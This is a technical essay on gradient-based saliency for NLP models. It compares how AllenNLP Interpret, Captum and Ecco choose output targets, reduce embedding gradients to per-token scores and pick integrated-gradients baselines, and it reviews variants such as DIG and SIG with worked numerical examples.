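A formula such as gradient × input leaves the programmer to decide which output to differentiate, how to combine the many numbers for one token into a single score, and how to scale the scores for display. AllenNLP Interpret, Captum and Ecco handle these choices differently, so the same model and text can produce different heatmaps, even when two libraries use the same name for a method.

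### AllenNLP Interpret

AllenNLP was a general library for building NLP models on PyTorch, and Interpret was the part that explained their predictions. Wallace and colleagues wanted the same code to work for a sentiment classifier, a model that finds names in text and a model that fills in missing words. These models return outputs of different shapes, so there is no obvious single number to differentiate. They also represent tokens differently. Some look up one fixed vector per word, while those using the language models ELMo and BERT compute vectors that depend on the rest of the sentence.

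For the first problem, AllenNLP Interpret used the loss, which training minimizes. An AllenNLP model returns a loss whenever it receives a label along with the text. In a classifier, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the model's probability for the label. Interpret runs the model once to get its prediction, then calls `predictions_to_labeled_instances()` to attach that prediction to the text as if it were the correct label. If a model gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive, the function labels the review "positive", and the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. Interpret doesn't use the true label because the aim is to explain the model's prediction, even when it is wrong.

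Some models make several predictions at once, such as a named entity recogniser that tags one phrase as a person, another as an organisation and a third as a place. For these models, the function returns one labelled copy of the text per tag, and the user gets a separate heatmap for each. A heatmap based on a single loss for the whole sentence would combine the words' influence on all three tags.

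The second problem was finding the embeddings in models that handle them differently. AllenNLP models convert tokens to vectors through a component called TokenEmbedder, and Interpret attaches a hook to it. The hook is a small function that PyTorch runs during the backward pass to save the gradient arriving at that component. Calling `get_gradients()` starts the backward pass and returns the saved gradients.

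With these two functions, adding a method or a model took little code. Wallace and colleagues reported that SmoothGrad took about ten lines on top of the vanilla gradient, plus about five for the demonstration server and one for the display. Adding a new model for a task already in the demonstrations meant changing one line. A classifier for a new task needed a three-line version of the labelling function and some code for the web page.

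AllenNLP Interpret covered six tasks at publication: reading comprehension, filling in masked words, text classification, textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), named entity recognition and coreference resolution (working out which phrases refer to the same thing). Its saliency methods were the vanilla gradient, integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of zero embeddings, and SmoothGrad, which added a little Gaussian noise to every embedding. It did not implement occlusion, but it included two methods that alter the text. HotFlip swaps words until the prediction changes, and input reduction deletes as many words as it can without changing the prediction.

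In one of the online demonstrations, BERT filled the gap before "rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". It gave "nurse" a probability of 47.1 per cent, "woman" 16.4 and "doctor" 10.0. Wallace and colleagues concluded from the heatmap that BERT used "her" and "emergency" to predict "nurse". This is plausible, but the heatmap doesn't fully support it. Its values were unsigned, so they could show that the loss was sensitive to the embedding of "her" but not whether the word made "nurse" more likely. Replacing "her" with "his" and comparing the probabilities would have shown this in one forward pass.

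Other demonstrations found an entailment model that predicted a contradiction when the input contained the word "politics", and a sentiment model that wrongly predicted the positive class because of the phrase "tony hawk style". These examples give developers useful leads on bugs, but because the researchers picked them, they don't show how often a heatmap would lead a developer to a real bug.

### The paper, the documentation and the code

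In the AllenNLP Interpret paper, all three saliency methods reduce a token's gradient to its L2 norm. The documentation is vaguer, and its *simple_gradient* page describes the output only as gradients of the loss, "normalized and sanitized". An early AllenNLP page introduces the IG and SmoothGrad functions with a sentence, evidently copied from the adversarial attack code, about finding edits that would change the prediction.

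AllenNLP Interpret's released code did not follow the paper. For the vanilla gradient, it multiplied each gradient by the token's embedding, summed the products, took the absolute value and divided by the total for the text. This is the absolute value of gradient × input, normalized over the text, which measures the size of a token's contribution but not its direction. A published "simple gradient" heatmap from AllenNLP may therefore show this score instead of sensitivity, if the researchers used the library's finished scores rather than taking norms of the raw gradients themselves.

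Until November 2020, a bug in Interpret affected some Transformer models. These models split words into subwords, but some AllenNLP tasks needed one vector per word, so the library merged the subword vectors after the Transformer's last layer. Interpret took its gradients at that point, which gave results that AllenNLP's *Changelog* calls "not very informative". Version 1.2.1 took the gradients at the embedding layer instead and merged the subwords separately.

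Suppose a classifier reads only the final vector of a marker token at the start of the text. Changing any other final vector does not affect its output, so every actual word would get a gradient of zero at that layer, however much the earlier layers had used it. Bastings and Filippova's criticism of attention also applies here, because vectors deep inside a model no longer represent single words. Old heatmaps from such models need to be recomputed before anyone relies on them.

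The same release fixed the code that finds the embedding layer of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, after an update to another library had broken it. In December 2020, version 1.3.0 let users name the embedding layer of a model built outside AllenNLP. In April 2021 the developers added influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples affected a prediction.

### The gradient of the loss and the gradient of the logit

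AllenNLP records no switch from the loss to the logit up to its last release, in October 2022. Many other tools differentiate the logit of the predicted class. The softmax formula shows why the two targets can rank tokens differently. With logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and predicted class c, the loss is

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Its gradient with respect to a token's embedding x is

∂L/∂x = −(1 − p_c) · ∂z_c/∂x + Σ pⱼ · ∂zⱼ/∂x

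where the sum runs over all classes except c. The first term is the gradient of the predicted logit, multiplied by a constant. The second adds the gradient of every rival logit, weighted by the rival's probability. With two classes the rival's probability is 1 − p_c, and the formula shortens to

∂L/∂x = −(1 − p_c) · ∂(z_c − z_rival)/∂x

The loss gradient therefore depends on how the gap between the two logits changes, while the logit gradient does not take the other class's logit into account. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive with a probability of 0.9, and each embedding is a single number. Increasing the number for "film" raises both logits at a rate of 2. Increasing the number for "great" raises the positive logit at a rate of 1 and lowers the negative logit at the same rate.

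| Token | Gradient of positive logit | Gradient of negative logit | Gradient of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| great | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |

"Film" ranks first by the logit gradient but scores zero by the loss gradient. The loss gradient better explains why the model chose "positive" over "negative", because adding the same amount to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The minus sign for "great" means that increasing its number would lower the loss, which favours the prediction. With more than two classes, the loss gradient weights each rival class by its probability, so a rival with a probability of 0.09 counts nine times as much as one with 0.01.

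A drawback of using the loss is that its gradients become small when the model is confident. Hugging Face's classifier gave the sentence "I hate this so much!" a probability of 0.9995, so the factor 1 − p_c is 0.0005, a thousandth of the 0.5 it would be for an undecided model. With the vanilla gradient, this factor is the same for every token in a text, so normalizing the scores removes it and leaves the same ranking as the logit gap would give, but also hides how small the gradients were.

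For IG and SmoothGrad, the factor can change the ranking within a single text, because both methods average gradients over many inputs and p_c differs between those inputs. IG applied to the loss gives more weight to points on the path where the model's confidence is still low and very little to points where it is already high. A word whose influence appears only late on the path, when the other words have nearly determined the prediction, will therefore get less credit than it would if IG were applied to the logit gap.

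### Captum

Facebook released Captum in 2019. In *Captum*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) aimed to support any PyTorch model, whether its input was text, images, audio, video or tabular data. They found that similar libraries supported PyTorch poorly and that most research on explaining models dealt with images. Captum's algorithms all share one calling pattern, so users can easily switch between them and compare the results.

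Captum gets this generality by leaving out anything specific to text. The user supplies a target, which is the index of the output to explain, and a function that runs the model. The function can be the model or any modification of it, so the output can be a logit, a probability or a loss. If the function ends in a softmax, the user will be explaining a probability, perhaps unintentionally, and its gradients shrink for confident predictions much as those of the loss do.

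Token IDs are integers, and PyTorch can't compute a gradient with respect to an integer. Captum users therefore have to pass in the embeddings directly or use one of the library's layer methods, which attribute the output to the values inside a chosen layer. Either way, Captum returns one score per input value. A text of 20 tokens with 768-dimensional embeddings produces 15,360 scores, which the user has to reduce to one per token.

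Captum's vanilla gradient class, `Saliency`, returns absolute values by default, as Simonyan and colleagues did for pixels. For text, this removes the signs before the user combines the embedding dimensions.

Captum uses 50 steps for IG by default. It places them with the Gauss-Legendre rule, which spaces the points unevenly and gives them different weights. The rule is very accurate for smooth functions, but networks often have kinks. The "truly great film" model has a kink where its first term levels off, so Captum's defaults would give "great" a score of about 2.09 instead of 2, and a total of about 3.69 instead of 3.6.

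Captum can use completeness to detect this kind of error. It has an option to return a convergence delta, which is the sum of the scores minus the difference between the outputs on the input and the baseline. Here the delta would be about 0.09, or 2.5 per cent of the total, which is within the 5 per cent margin that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested. Captum does not return the delta by default.

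If the user doesn't pass a baseline to the same call, Captum uses zeros. Kokhlikyan and colleagues warn that users need to choose the baseline carefully, but their software makes it easy to skip that choice, and people who skip it rarely say so when they present a heatmap. Users can also turn off IG's final multiplication by the distance from the baseline. Captum's documentation calls the result a local attribution, which is a sensitivity score, and the usual version a global attribution, which is a contribution score. Only the contribution scores satisfy completeness.

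Captum implements SmoothGrad through a wrapper called NoiseTunnel rather than a separate class. NoiseTunnel runs another method on noisy copies of the input and combines the results, either by averaging them, as in SmoothGrad, or by using one of two variants based on their squares and their variance. It accepts most of Captum's methods, so users can also smooth IG or gradient × input.

By default, Captum's `Saliency` takes the absolute values of gradients before `NoiseTunnel` averages them, which departs from SmoothGrad as Smilkov and colleagues defined it. Suppose the gradient for one input is 3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half. SmoothGrad averages these to 0, while Captum averages the absolute values and gets 3. An input can therefore score as highly important only because its gradient fluctuates, even though SmoothGrad was meant to smooth out such fluctuations. Users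 who want the original method have to switch the absolute values off.

Two further classes perturb the input. Feature Ablation replaces a feature, or a group of features, with its baseline value and records the change in the output. Occlusion does the same with a rectangular block that moves across the input. For text, the user has to group all the dimensions of a token's embedding so that the software replaces them together. Otherwise, Feature Ablation would replace one dimension at a time, which doesn't correspond to any possible edit of the text.

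Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured running times on an image classifier. On one graphics processor, IG with 2,990 steps took 41.62 seconds and Feature Ablation took 140.4 seconds. On eight processors, they took 15.06 and 22.02 seconds. The image contained about 150,000 numbers, so these figures are a poor guide to running times on text, where occluding each word of a 20-word review takes only 21 forward passes.

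Captum's main text example applied integrated gradients (IG) to a classifier of IMDB reviews and kept the signs of the attributions, showing tokens that favoured the predicted class in green and tokens that counted against it in red. Captum also included a browser tool for inspecting examples and two measures of explanation quality, infidelity and max-sensitivity.

### Ecco

Jay Alammar released Ecco in 2021 for language models that generate text, and built its best-known examples around OpenAI's GPT-2. These models predict one token, append it to the text and repeat, so a single answer involves many predictions. Ecco makes a heatmap for each generated token, covering the prompt and the tokens generated before it. In a notebook, the user can hover over an output token and see the earlier tokens change colour.

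Ecco's original method starts from the logit z of the token that the model generated. It multiplies the gradient for each earlier token by that token's embedding, entry by entry, and takes the L2 norm of the resulting list:

Ecco score = ‖xᵢ ⊙ ∂z/∂xᵢ‖

Here ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, and the bars denote the norm. Ecco then divides each score by the total, so the scores for one output token add to 100%. A 20-token answer takes 20 backward passes.

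Using the logit has the weakness that the "film" example showed. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. A prompt word that raised all the logits equally would not affect which token came next, but it could still get a high score. Explaining why the model wrote "Paris" and not "London" requires the difference between those two logits.

Later versions of Ecco use Captum to compute attributions, so users can view integrated gradients and several other methods in the same display. The L2 norm remains the usual reduction.

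### From many numbers to one

The reduction alone can change which token ranks first. Suppose token A has the gradient (3, −3) and the embedding (0.1, 0.1), and token B has (1, 1) for both.

| Reduction | Token A | Token B | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient (AllenNLP Interpret's paper) | 4.24 | 1.41 | A |
| Sum of absolute gradients (Captum's `Saliency`, then a sum) | 6 | 2 | A |
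| Dot product of gradient and embedding (signed gradient × input) | 0 | 2 | B |
| L2 norm of gradient × input (Ecco) | 0.42 | 1.41 | B |

Token A has a large gradient but a small embedding, so it ranks first by sensitivity but lower by contribution. Its dot product and Ecco's norm differ because multiplying its gradient by its embedding gives 0.3 in one dimension and −0.3 in the other. The dot product adds these values to get 0, while the norm squares them first, so they don't cancel.

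Whether A's 0.3 and −0.3 should cancel depends on how the model uses them. If the output is a weighted sum of the embedding entries, they add up to zero and A contributes nothing, so setting A's embedding to zero would leave the output unchanged. Ecco would still give A 23 per cent and B 77 per cent, and a reader would naturally conclude that A was responsible for nearly a quarter of the prediction.

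A norm also doesn't distinguish tokens that support a prediction from tokens that oppose it. If we add a token C with the gradient (−1, −1) and the embedding (1, 1), its dot product is −2, which cancels B's contribution of 2, but its norm is 1.41, the same as B's.

Completeness fails for the same reason. In a linear model with a zero baseline, the dot products 0, 2 and −2 add up to 0, which is the change in the output, but the norms add up to about 3.25. Rescaling can't fix this, because the norms are all positive and the correct total is zero. IG also loses completeness if the software applies a norm at the end, as Wallace and colleagues' paper describes, so users have to check IG's convergence before taking the norm.

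A sum and a norm can differ much more in real embeddings than in two dimensions. For a list of 768 products, the absolute value of the sum can be anywhere from zero to about 28 times the norm, depending on how much the products cancel. The norm alone doesn't measure this cancellation.

The norm of the gradient alone is easier to defend. It equals the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves a small distance in any direction, which is a reasonable definition of sensitivity. The norm of gradient × input has no comparable meaning, and it depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. Rotating all the embeddings by 45 degrees and undoing the rotation in the model's first layer would leave every prediction the same. But in the example, A's embedding would become (0.14, 0) and its gradient (0, −4.24), so Ecco's score for A would drop from 0.42 to 0, while B's would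 rise from 1.41 to 2. The dot products and gradient norms would not change.

This conflicts with Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom that models with the same outputs should get the same scores. The signed sum is therefore the better reduction for contributions. It can still mislead, because a token whose products cancel at the current gradient may be one that the model uses in a non-linear way. But that error comes from the gradient × input approximation, and using a norm doesn't correct it.

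The table below sums up the libraries' usual settings. The AllenNLP column follows the paper, except for normalization, which comes from the documentation.

| | AllenNLP Interpret | Captum | Ecco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Loss, with the model's own prediction as label | Any output the user selects | Logit of each generated token |
| Reduction | L2 norm of the gradient | None | L2 norm of gradient × input |
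| Sign | Lost | Lost by default for the vanilla gradient, kept for IG and gradient × input | Lost |
| Baseline | Zero embeddings for IG | User's choice for IG, otherwise zeros | None in the original method |
| Normalization | Within each text | None | Scores for each generated token add up to 100 per cent |

A paper that names only the library and the method omits much of what a reader needs to reproduce its heatmaps. For Captum, the missing details include the reduction, because each user has to write their own.

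### The libraries in 2026

AllenNLP is no longer under development. Its last release, version 2.10.1 in October 2022, only updated dependencies, and its home page set 16 December 2022 as the end of bug fixes. According to the notice there, most parts of the library have recommended replacements, but Interpret has no alternative and needs a volunteer maintainer. Captum already offered all three of Interpret's saliency methods, so the notice was more accurate about the package as a whole, which combined those methods with word-swapping attacks and ready-made displays for six tasks. Installing AllenNLP from source requires Python 3.7 or 3.8, which are no longer officially supported, so repeating an old experiment now means recreating an old software environment.

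Captum has lasted better, partly because other tools build on it. Its developers have added classes for explaining generated text, Ecco's speciality, while Ecco has seen little development since 2022. The gradient explainer in ferret, a library for comparing explanations of text classifiers, imports Captum's versions of the vanilla gradient, gradient × input and IG. By default, the explainer multiplies the gradient by the input, whereas Captum's `Saliency` returns the absolute gradient.

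Interpreto, a newer tool, works with both classifiers and text generators. According to for-sight-ai's *Saliency* page, the library differentiates an output, such as a class logit or a token's probability, with respect to the embeddings, and then itself reduces the result to one score per token.

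## Experiments that change the baseline

By default, AllenNLP Interpret and Captum both calculate integrated gradients (IG) from a baseline of zero vectors, which stand in for missing words. Researchers who changed the stand-in but kept the model fixed often got different results. In one set of tests, this change had a larger effect than redesigning the method.

### Why text has no black image

With photographs, the usual baseline is a black image, which Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, considers a natural choice because it contains no information. It isn't perfectly neutral, because black pixels always score zero, as they do with gradient × input. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, notes that IG therefore misses black regions that contributed to the prediction. Still, a black image is a real image that people can inspect and a classifier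 can process.

Integrated gradients (IG) starts its path from one baseline vector per token, so an empty text, which has no embeddings, can't serve as the baseline. The common choices all have one of two problems. Either the vector is the embedding of a vocabulary token and carries whatever meaning the model learned for that token, or it matches no token and the model was not trained on it.

| Baseline | Argument for it | Objection |
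|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | Unimportant words tend to have short vectors | No token has this vector |
| Padding token | It is filler without meaning | Models normally skip it |
| Mask token | BERT learned to read it as a missing word | Many models have none, and classifiers rarely see it in their final training |
| Unknown-word token | Models meet it in ordinary texts | It suggests a rare word, not an absent one |
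| Average embedding | It favours no particular word | No token has this vector |

Some researchers choose something else again. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of steering language models, uses the embedding of a single space.

Using padding as an IG baseline makes the model read as text something it normally skips, though padding looks like the obvious candidate. Software adds padding to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length, and tells the model to ignore those positions. An IG baseline can't keep that instruction, because tokens at ignored positions would have no effect on the output. Enguehard argues that training leaves the padding vector untouched, so it might lie close to a meaningful word by chance. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect that training does change it. Neither account makes padding neutral,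 and in the Qwen family of models the padding token also marks the end of a text, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) mentions.

The mask token is a more plausible baseline for models such as BERT, which learned to predict the words it hides. But Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, point out that fine-tuning, the later training on a particular task, does not use the mask token. BERT's original training also hid only part of each sentence, so a text made entirely of masks is unusual even for BERT.

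*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a stronger case for using the mask as the baseline in a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually filling in masked positions and is therefore trained on heavily masked texts. Autoregressive models, which generate one token after another, have no trained equivalent of the mask.

Researchers also have to decide whether the baseline should replace the marker tokens at the start and end of a text. If it does, the markers can receive attribution that would otherwise go to the words. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used a baseline of zeros for every token of a chat model's input, and the tokens that format the conversation received 36 per cent of the total attribution, much of it at the marker that starts the text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological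 semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) kept the markers' real embeddings in the baseline, so the markers did not differ from it and scored zero.

Token positions raise a similar problem. BERT adds a vector for each token's position to the vector for the token itself. If the software zeroes only the token vector, the baseline still contains the position vector. If it zeroes the sum, the token's score also includes the effect of its position.

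### What a convergence check can't detect

The small model for "truly great film" shows how much the choice of baseline can change the attributions. Its output was 2·min(a, 1) + 3b + c, with a = 4 for "great", b = 0.2 for "truly" and c = 1 for "film". From an all-zero baseline, IG attributes 2 to "great", 0.6 to "truly" and 1 to "film".

If the baseline is all ones, "great" scores 0 because the output is flat between a = 1 and a = 4. "Film" also scores 0 because its value is already 1. "Truly" goes from 1 to 0.2, a change of −0.8, and its gradient is 3, so it scores −2.4. "Truly" ranked last before, but it now has the only nonzero score, which counts against the positive class.

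| Baseline (a, b, c) | Output at baseline | great | truly | film | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 0 | −2.4 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |

Completeness holds in every row because the scores sum to 3.6 minus the output at the baseline. Captum's convergence check would look slightly better for the all-ones baseline than for the zeros, because the path from zeros crosses the kink at a = 1. The check only tests the arithmetic along the path, so it can't show whether the baseline is a sensible starting point.

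Sundararajan and colleagues also advise developers to choose a baseline with an output near zero. The baseline in the last row of the table passes this test too, yet it assigns all the attribution to "truly". Sundararajan and colleagues were aware that a baseline could pass and still distort the attributions. For example, someone could very slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" was zero, and the attributions could then contain artefacts of the alteration. An output of zero also may not be neutral. If a two-class model outputs the probability of "positive", zero means that the model is certain the text is negative, and a neutral baseline would score 0.5.

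Applying the near-zero rule to real models has led to different choices of baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu recorded a sentiment model's output on texts made only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens. At 50 tokens the output was 0.08 for masks and 0.69 for padding, so they chose the mask. At one token, though, the outputs were almost equal, at 1.36 and 1.40. Aghababaei and colleagues ran the same comparison on a RoBERTa-based model, adding zero vectors and average embeddings, and found that zero vectors gave the output closest to zero at nearly every length.

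### Tests that changed only the baseline

To check the rankings, Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial words into some of the training texts so that these words determined the label, and confirmed that the trained models relied on them. A good method should then rank those words first. For cases where a single inserted word determined the label, they measured how often IG ranked it first for a BERT classifier. Padding was the best baseline on SST2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, where IG ranked the word first in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent with masks and 29 per cent with a zero baseline. On full IMDB reviews, which are longer, padding was the worst at 28 per cent, compared with 99 per cent with masks and 59 per cent with a zero baseline.

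The mask's advantage over zeros was smaller when the label depended on two words, and it disappeared in two of the nine tests. For an LSTM, all the baselines found a single inserted word at least 99 per cent of the time when the researchers explained the logit. These results come from one training run per model. The BERT scores for the zero baseline match those for gradient × input to two decimal places in all nine tests. Bastings and colleagues conclude that extra steps along the path gain nothing. Such an exact match is surprising in a model as non-linear as BERT, so the zero-baseline figures deserve some caution.

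Aghababaei and colleagues found a much weaker effect in 2025. Their model scores texts for agency, meaning how strongly the wording conveys the pursuit of goals. They ran IG with 300 steps on 4,735 tweets and sentences, using zeros, masks, padding and the average embedding as baselines. They judged the word rankings by measuring how the output changed when they removed the highest-scoring words and when they kept only those words. The baselines performed very similarly, but masks were consistently and significantly the worst. Masks also had the smallest completeness error, so a developer choosing a baseline by its convergence check would have chosen the one with the worst rankings.

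Both studies measured the quality of the rankings, but not how many words changed places. Nguyen measured this on OLMoE, a generative model, as it answered 120 factual questions. The first run set the whole baseline to zero vectors. The second restored the real embeddings of the tokens the model had already written, so that only the prompt could receive credit. The two rankings of the prompt's tokens had a rank correlation of 0.63. Their top-five lists shared 56 per cent of their tokens on average, so more than two of the five changed. The experiment did not compare zeros with padding or masks, so it doesn't show which of them is best for current generative models.

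### The path between baseline and text

Even with an agreed baseline, IG's straight path from the baseline to the text passes through vectors that match no word. A point halfway between padding and "great" is not the embedding of "fairly good" or of anything else. Since IG moves all the tokens at once, the model receives a whole sentence of such vectors. It still produces an output and a gradient, but it was not trained to handle such inputs sensibly.

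The path from the baseline to the input can change the scores even when the baseline and input stay the same. For the output u·v with u = v = 1 and a zero baseline, the straight path gives each word 0.5. If u instead rises to 1 before v moves, the gradient for u is zero while u rises, so u scores 0 and v scores 1. The scores add up to 1 on either path, so checking completeness can't show which path is better.

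The straight path is harder to integrate gradients along in newer mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. As the embeddings move along the path, the model switches sub-networks and its output jumps, which gradients do not capture. Nguyen found a median completeness error of 56 per cent with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. Using the sub-networks chosen for the real text along the whole path lowered the error at 200 steps to 17 per cent.

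Despite the errors, the original rankings beat random ones for 91 per cent of target tokens in a test that removed the top-ranked tokens first. The size of the error was only weakly related to how well the rankings did. A failed convergence check therefore doesn't show that a ranking is useless, although the scores can't be read as shares of the output.

### Discretized Integrated Gradients

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, proposed bending the path so that it passes near real words. Their method, DIG, starts at a word's embedding and works back towards the baseline, which is the padding token:

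1. Look up the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. The "greedy" version takes the neighbour that step 3 would alter least, and the "max-count" version takes the one with the most dimensions already between the word and the baseline.
3. Correct every dimension of the anchor that falls outside that range, by replacing it with the word's own value moved a small step towards the baseline. The result is the next point on the path.
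4. Repeat from the anchor until the path has enough points.
5. At each point, multiply the gradient in every dimension by the distance to the next point, then add up the products.

Suppose a word has the embedding (4, 2), the baseline is (0, 0) and the path has ten steps. If the anchor is (3, 2.5), its first number stays the same because it is between 0 and 4. Its second is outside the range from 0 to 2, so the method replaces it with 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The next point on the path is therefore (3, 1.8), which is near a real word but not equal to one. Step 3 ensures that no dimension moves away from the baseline and back. Sanyal and Ren considered this necessary for approximating the integral, but Enguehard later argued that it isn't.

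Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, with separate classifiers for SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes reviews. One of their measures was comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores. A larger fall is better. On SST2, DIG raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310 for DistilBERT and from 0.237 to 0.292 for BERT. The gains for RoBERTa were small or absent, and on IMDB its comprehensiveness fell from 0.226 to 0.198. They nevertheless report that DIG beat the older methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

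DIG may not work for the reason Sanyal and Ren give. The points on its path were closer to real words than those on IG's, by about a third for DistilBERT on SST2. But when Sanyal and Ren chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, they kept most of the improvement over IG. On another of their deletion measures, where lower is better, IG scored −0.446 on IMDB, random anchors −0.834 and the best version of DIG −0.878. A random anchor usually needs many corrections, so the resulting point may not be near any word.

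DIG also makes completeness harder to achieve. Adding steps reduces the error in IG, but in DIG it lengthens the path, and the error for DistilBERT rose from 2.3 per cent at 10 steps to 11 per cent at 300. Sanyal and Ren reduced the error by inserting midpoints between the existing points. Sinha Roy and Kundu ran DIG on several datasets and report median errors from 30 to 110 per cent.

### Sequential Integrated Gradients

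Enguehard also objected to the straight path, because moving all the words at once could produce a sentence with a different meaning, even if every point on the path were a real word. Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) therefore moves one word at a time. It replaces the first word with the mask token, leaves the rest intact, and averages the gradient for that position along the line from the mask to the word. It then multiplies this average by the distance from the mask to the word in each dimension and adds up the results to get the word's score. The method repeats this for every word, then divides all the scores by a common factor.

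Enguehard used the same three models and datasets as Sanyal and Ren and tried both masks and padding as the baseline. The table shows comprehensiveness on SST2.

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| DIG | Padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| SIG | Padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| IG | Mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| DIG | Mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
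| SIG | Mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

Switching IG's baseline from padding to mask tokens improved its score far more than DIG's new path did. IG with masks had higher comprehensiveness than DIG for every model and dataset. SIG scored highest in most settings, but IG with masks beat it for RoBERTa on IMDB and DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes.

Something besides the baseline seems to have differed between the two sets of runs, because some deletion results also changed for gradient × input, which has no baseline. But the comprehensiveness of gradient × input barely changed, so IG's large gain on that measure is probably real.

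These results seem to conflict with those of Aghababaei and colleagues, who found masks slightly worse than padding. The two studies used different tasks and classifiers, and neither shows which difference was responsible. Aghababaei and colleagues also tried SIG with zeros in place of masks. It improved on IG only in comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to ten tokens, and it took ten times as long to run.

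Sinha Roy and Kundu changed both the path and the baseline. Their version of DIG spaces its points more evenly and starts from mask tokens. On DistilBERT and SST2, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.389, against 0.248 for IG. But that IG figure is identical to Sanyal and Ren's, which came from a padding baseline. Enguehard got 0.445 on the same model and dataset using plain IG with a mask baseline, so the gain over 0.248 is little evidence that the new path helps.

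SIG moves only one word at a time, so completeness applies to each word separately. Before the final division, a word's score must therefore equal the output on the full text minus the output with that word masked, which is its occlusion score. Enguehard states this equality but does not include occlusion in the experiments. Apart from numerical error, SIG must rank the words exactly as occlusion with a mask does, whatever path it takes. For a 25-word sentence with 50 steps per word, SIG needs 1,250 forward and backward passes, while occlusion needs 26 forward passes.

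This also helps explain why SIG does well in deletion tests, which favour methods that work by deletion. SIG also shares occlusion's weakness of giving redundant words, such as "superb" and "brilliant", a score of zero.

### Deleting, masking or zeroing a word

Occlusion avoids the path but still has to replace the word or delete it. In the film review "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", deleting "hate" breaks the grammar and moves every later word one place to the left, so the fall in the output includes the effects of both changes. Masking the word keeps the others in place, but a model trained to fill gaps may predict a hostile verb from the rest of the sentence, making "hate" look less important than it is. Zeroing the vector also preserves positions, but gives the model an input that no text produces. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses zeroing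 and preserves both the length of the text and the model's attention to the blank position.

SIG's scores are occlusion scores, so Enguehard's tables also show how much the choice of replacement token affects occlusion. Switching between padding and masks changed SIG's comprehensiveness by less than 0.05 in eight of the nine settings. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, where it was 0.291 with padding and 0.404 with masks. On these models, occlusion was usually less sensitive to the replacement than IG was. That makes sense, because occlusion keeps the real text around the replacement, while IG starts from a text made up entirely of replacement tokens.

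Bastings and colleagues compared ways of hiding words in LIME, a method that hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. LIME usually found the inserted words more reliably with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, and deleting words did worst on average. Most of the differences between the two tokens were small, but in one test on SST2, where the label depended on two words together, LIME found 88 per cent of those words with the unknown-word token and 62 per cent with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to handle unknown words during fine-tuning. The gap might be smaller for occlusion, which hides one word at a time, because LIME hides many at once.

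*Jacobian Scopes* tested newer generative models from the LLaMA and Qwen families, replacing the highest-ranked tokens first with zeros and then with padding. The new gradient methods it proposes ranked the same relative to the older ones under both replacements. This suggests that some comparisons between methods don't depend on the replacement, though an individual heatmap still might.

### The baseline as part of the question

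None of this is a problem if the baseline is regarded as part of the question. In the "truly great film" example, the question with the zero baseline is why the output is 3.6 and not 0. With the all-ones baseline, it is why the output is 3.6 and not 6, and the correct answer is that the value for "truly" is 0.8 lower than in the baseline, which lowers the output by 2.4 points. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes the view that the baseline determines what the scores measure. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another variant of IG, cites earlier work in which each baseline represents a different notion of missing information.

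Nguyen's two rankings are easier to accept on this view, since they measure different things and need not match. Zeroing everything shows which of the available tokens helped predict the next one, while keeping the written tokens fixed shows what the prompt contributed, given what the model had already written.

The defence works only if someone can put the contrast into words, which nobody can do with zero vectors. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that IG showed no discernible pattern with a zero baseline, and suggests that zeros may not suit word embeddings. A real sentence would be easier to interpret, but it creates other problems. If the baseline is the same review with "terrible" in place of "great", IG attributes the entire difference in output to that one word, which a single forward pass would have shown. If the baseline is an unrelated review,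 IG pairs the tokens of the two texts by position, even though the paired tokens have nothing to do with one another.

A mask baseline gives a clear contrast between a word being known and being unknown, but only for models that learned to treat masks as missing information. For models such as GPT-2, Enguehard recommends padding, while Sinha Roy and Kundu accept either padding or zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* objects that autoregressive models never learned to treat padding or zeros as missing information.

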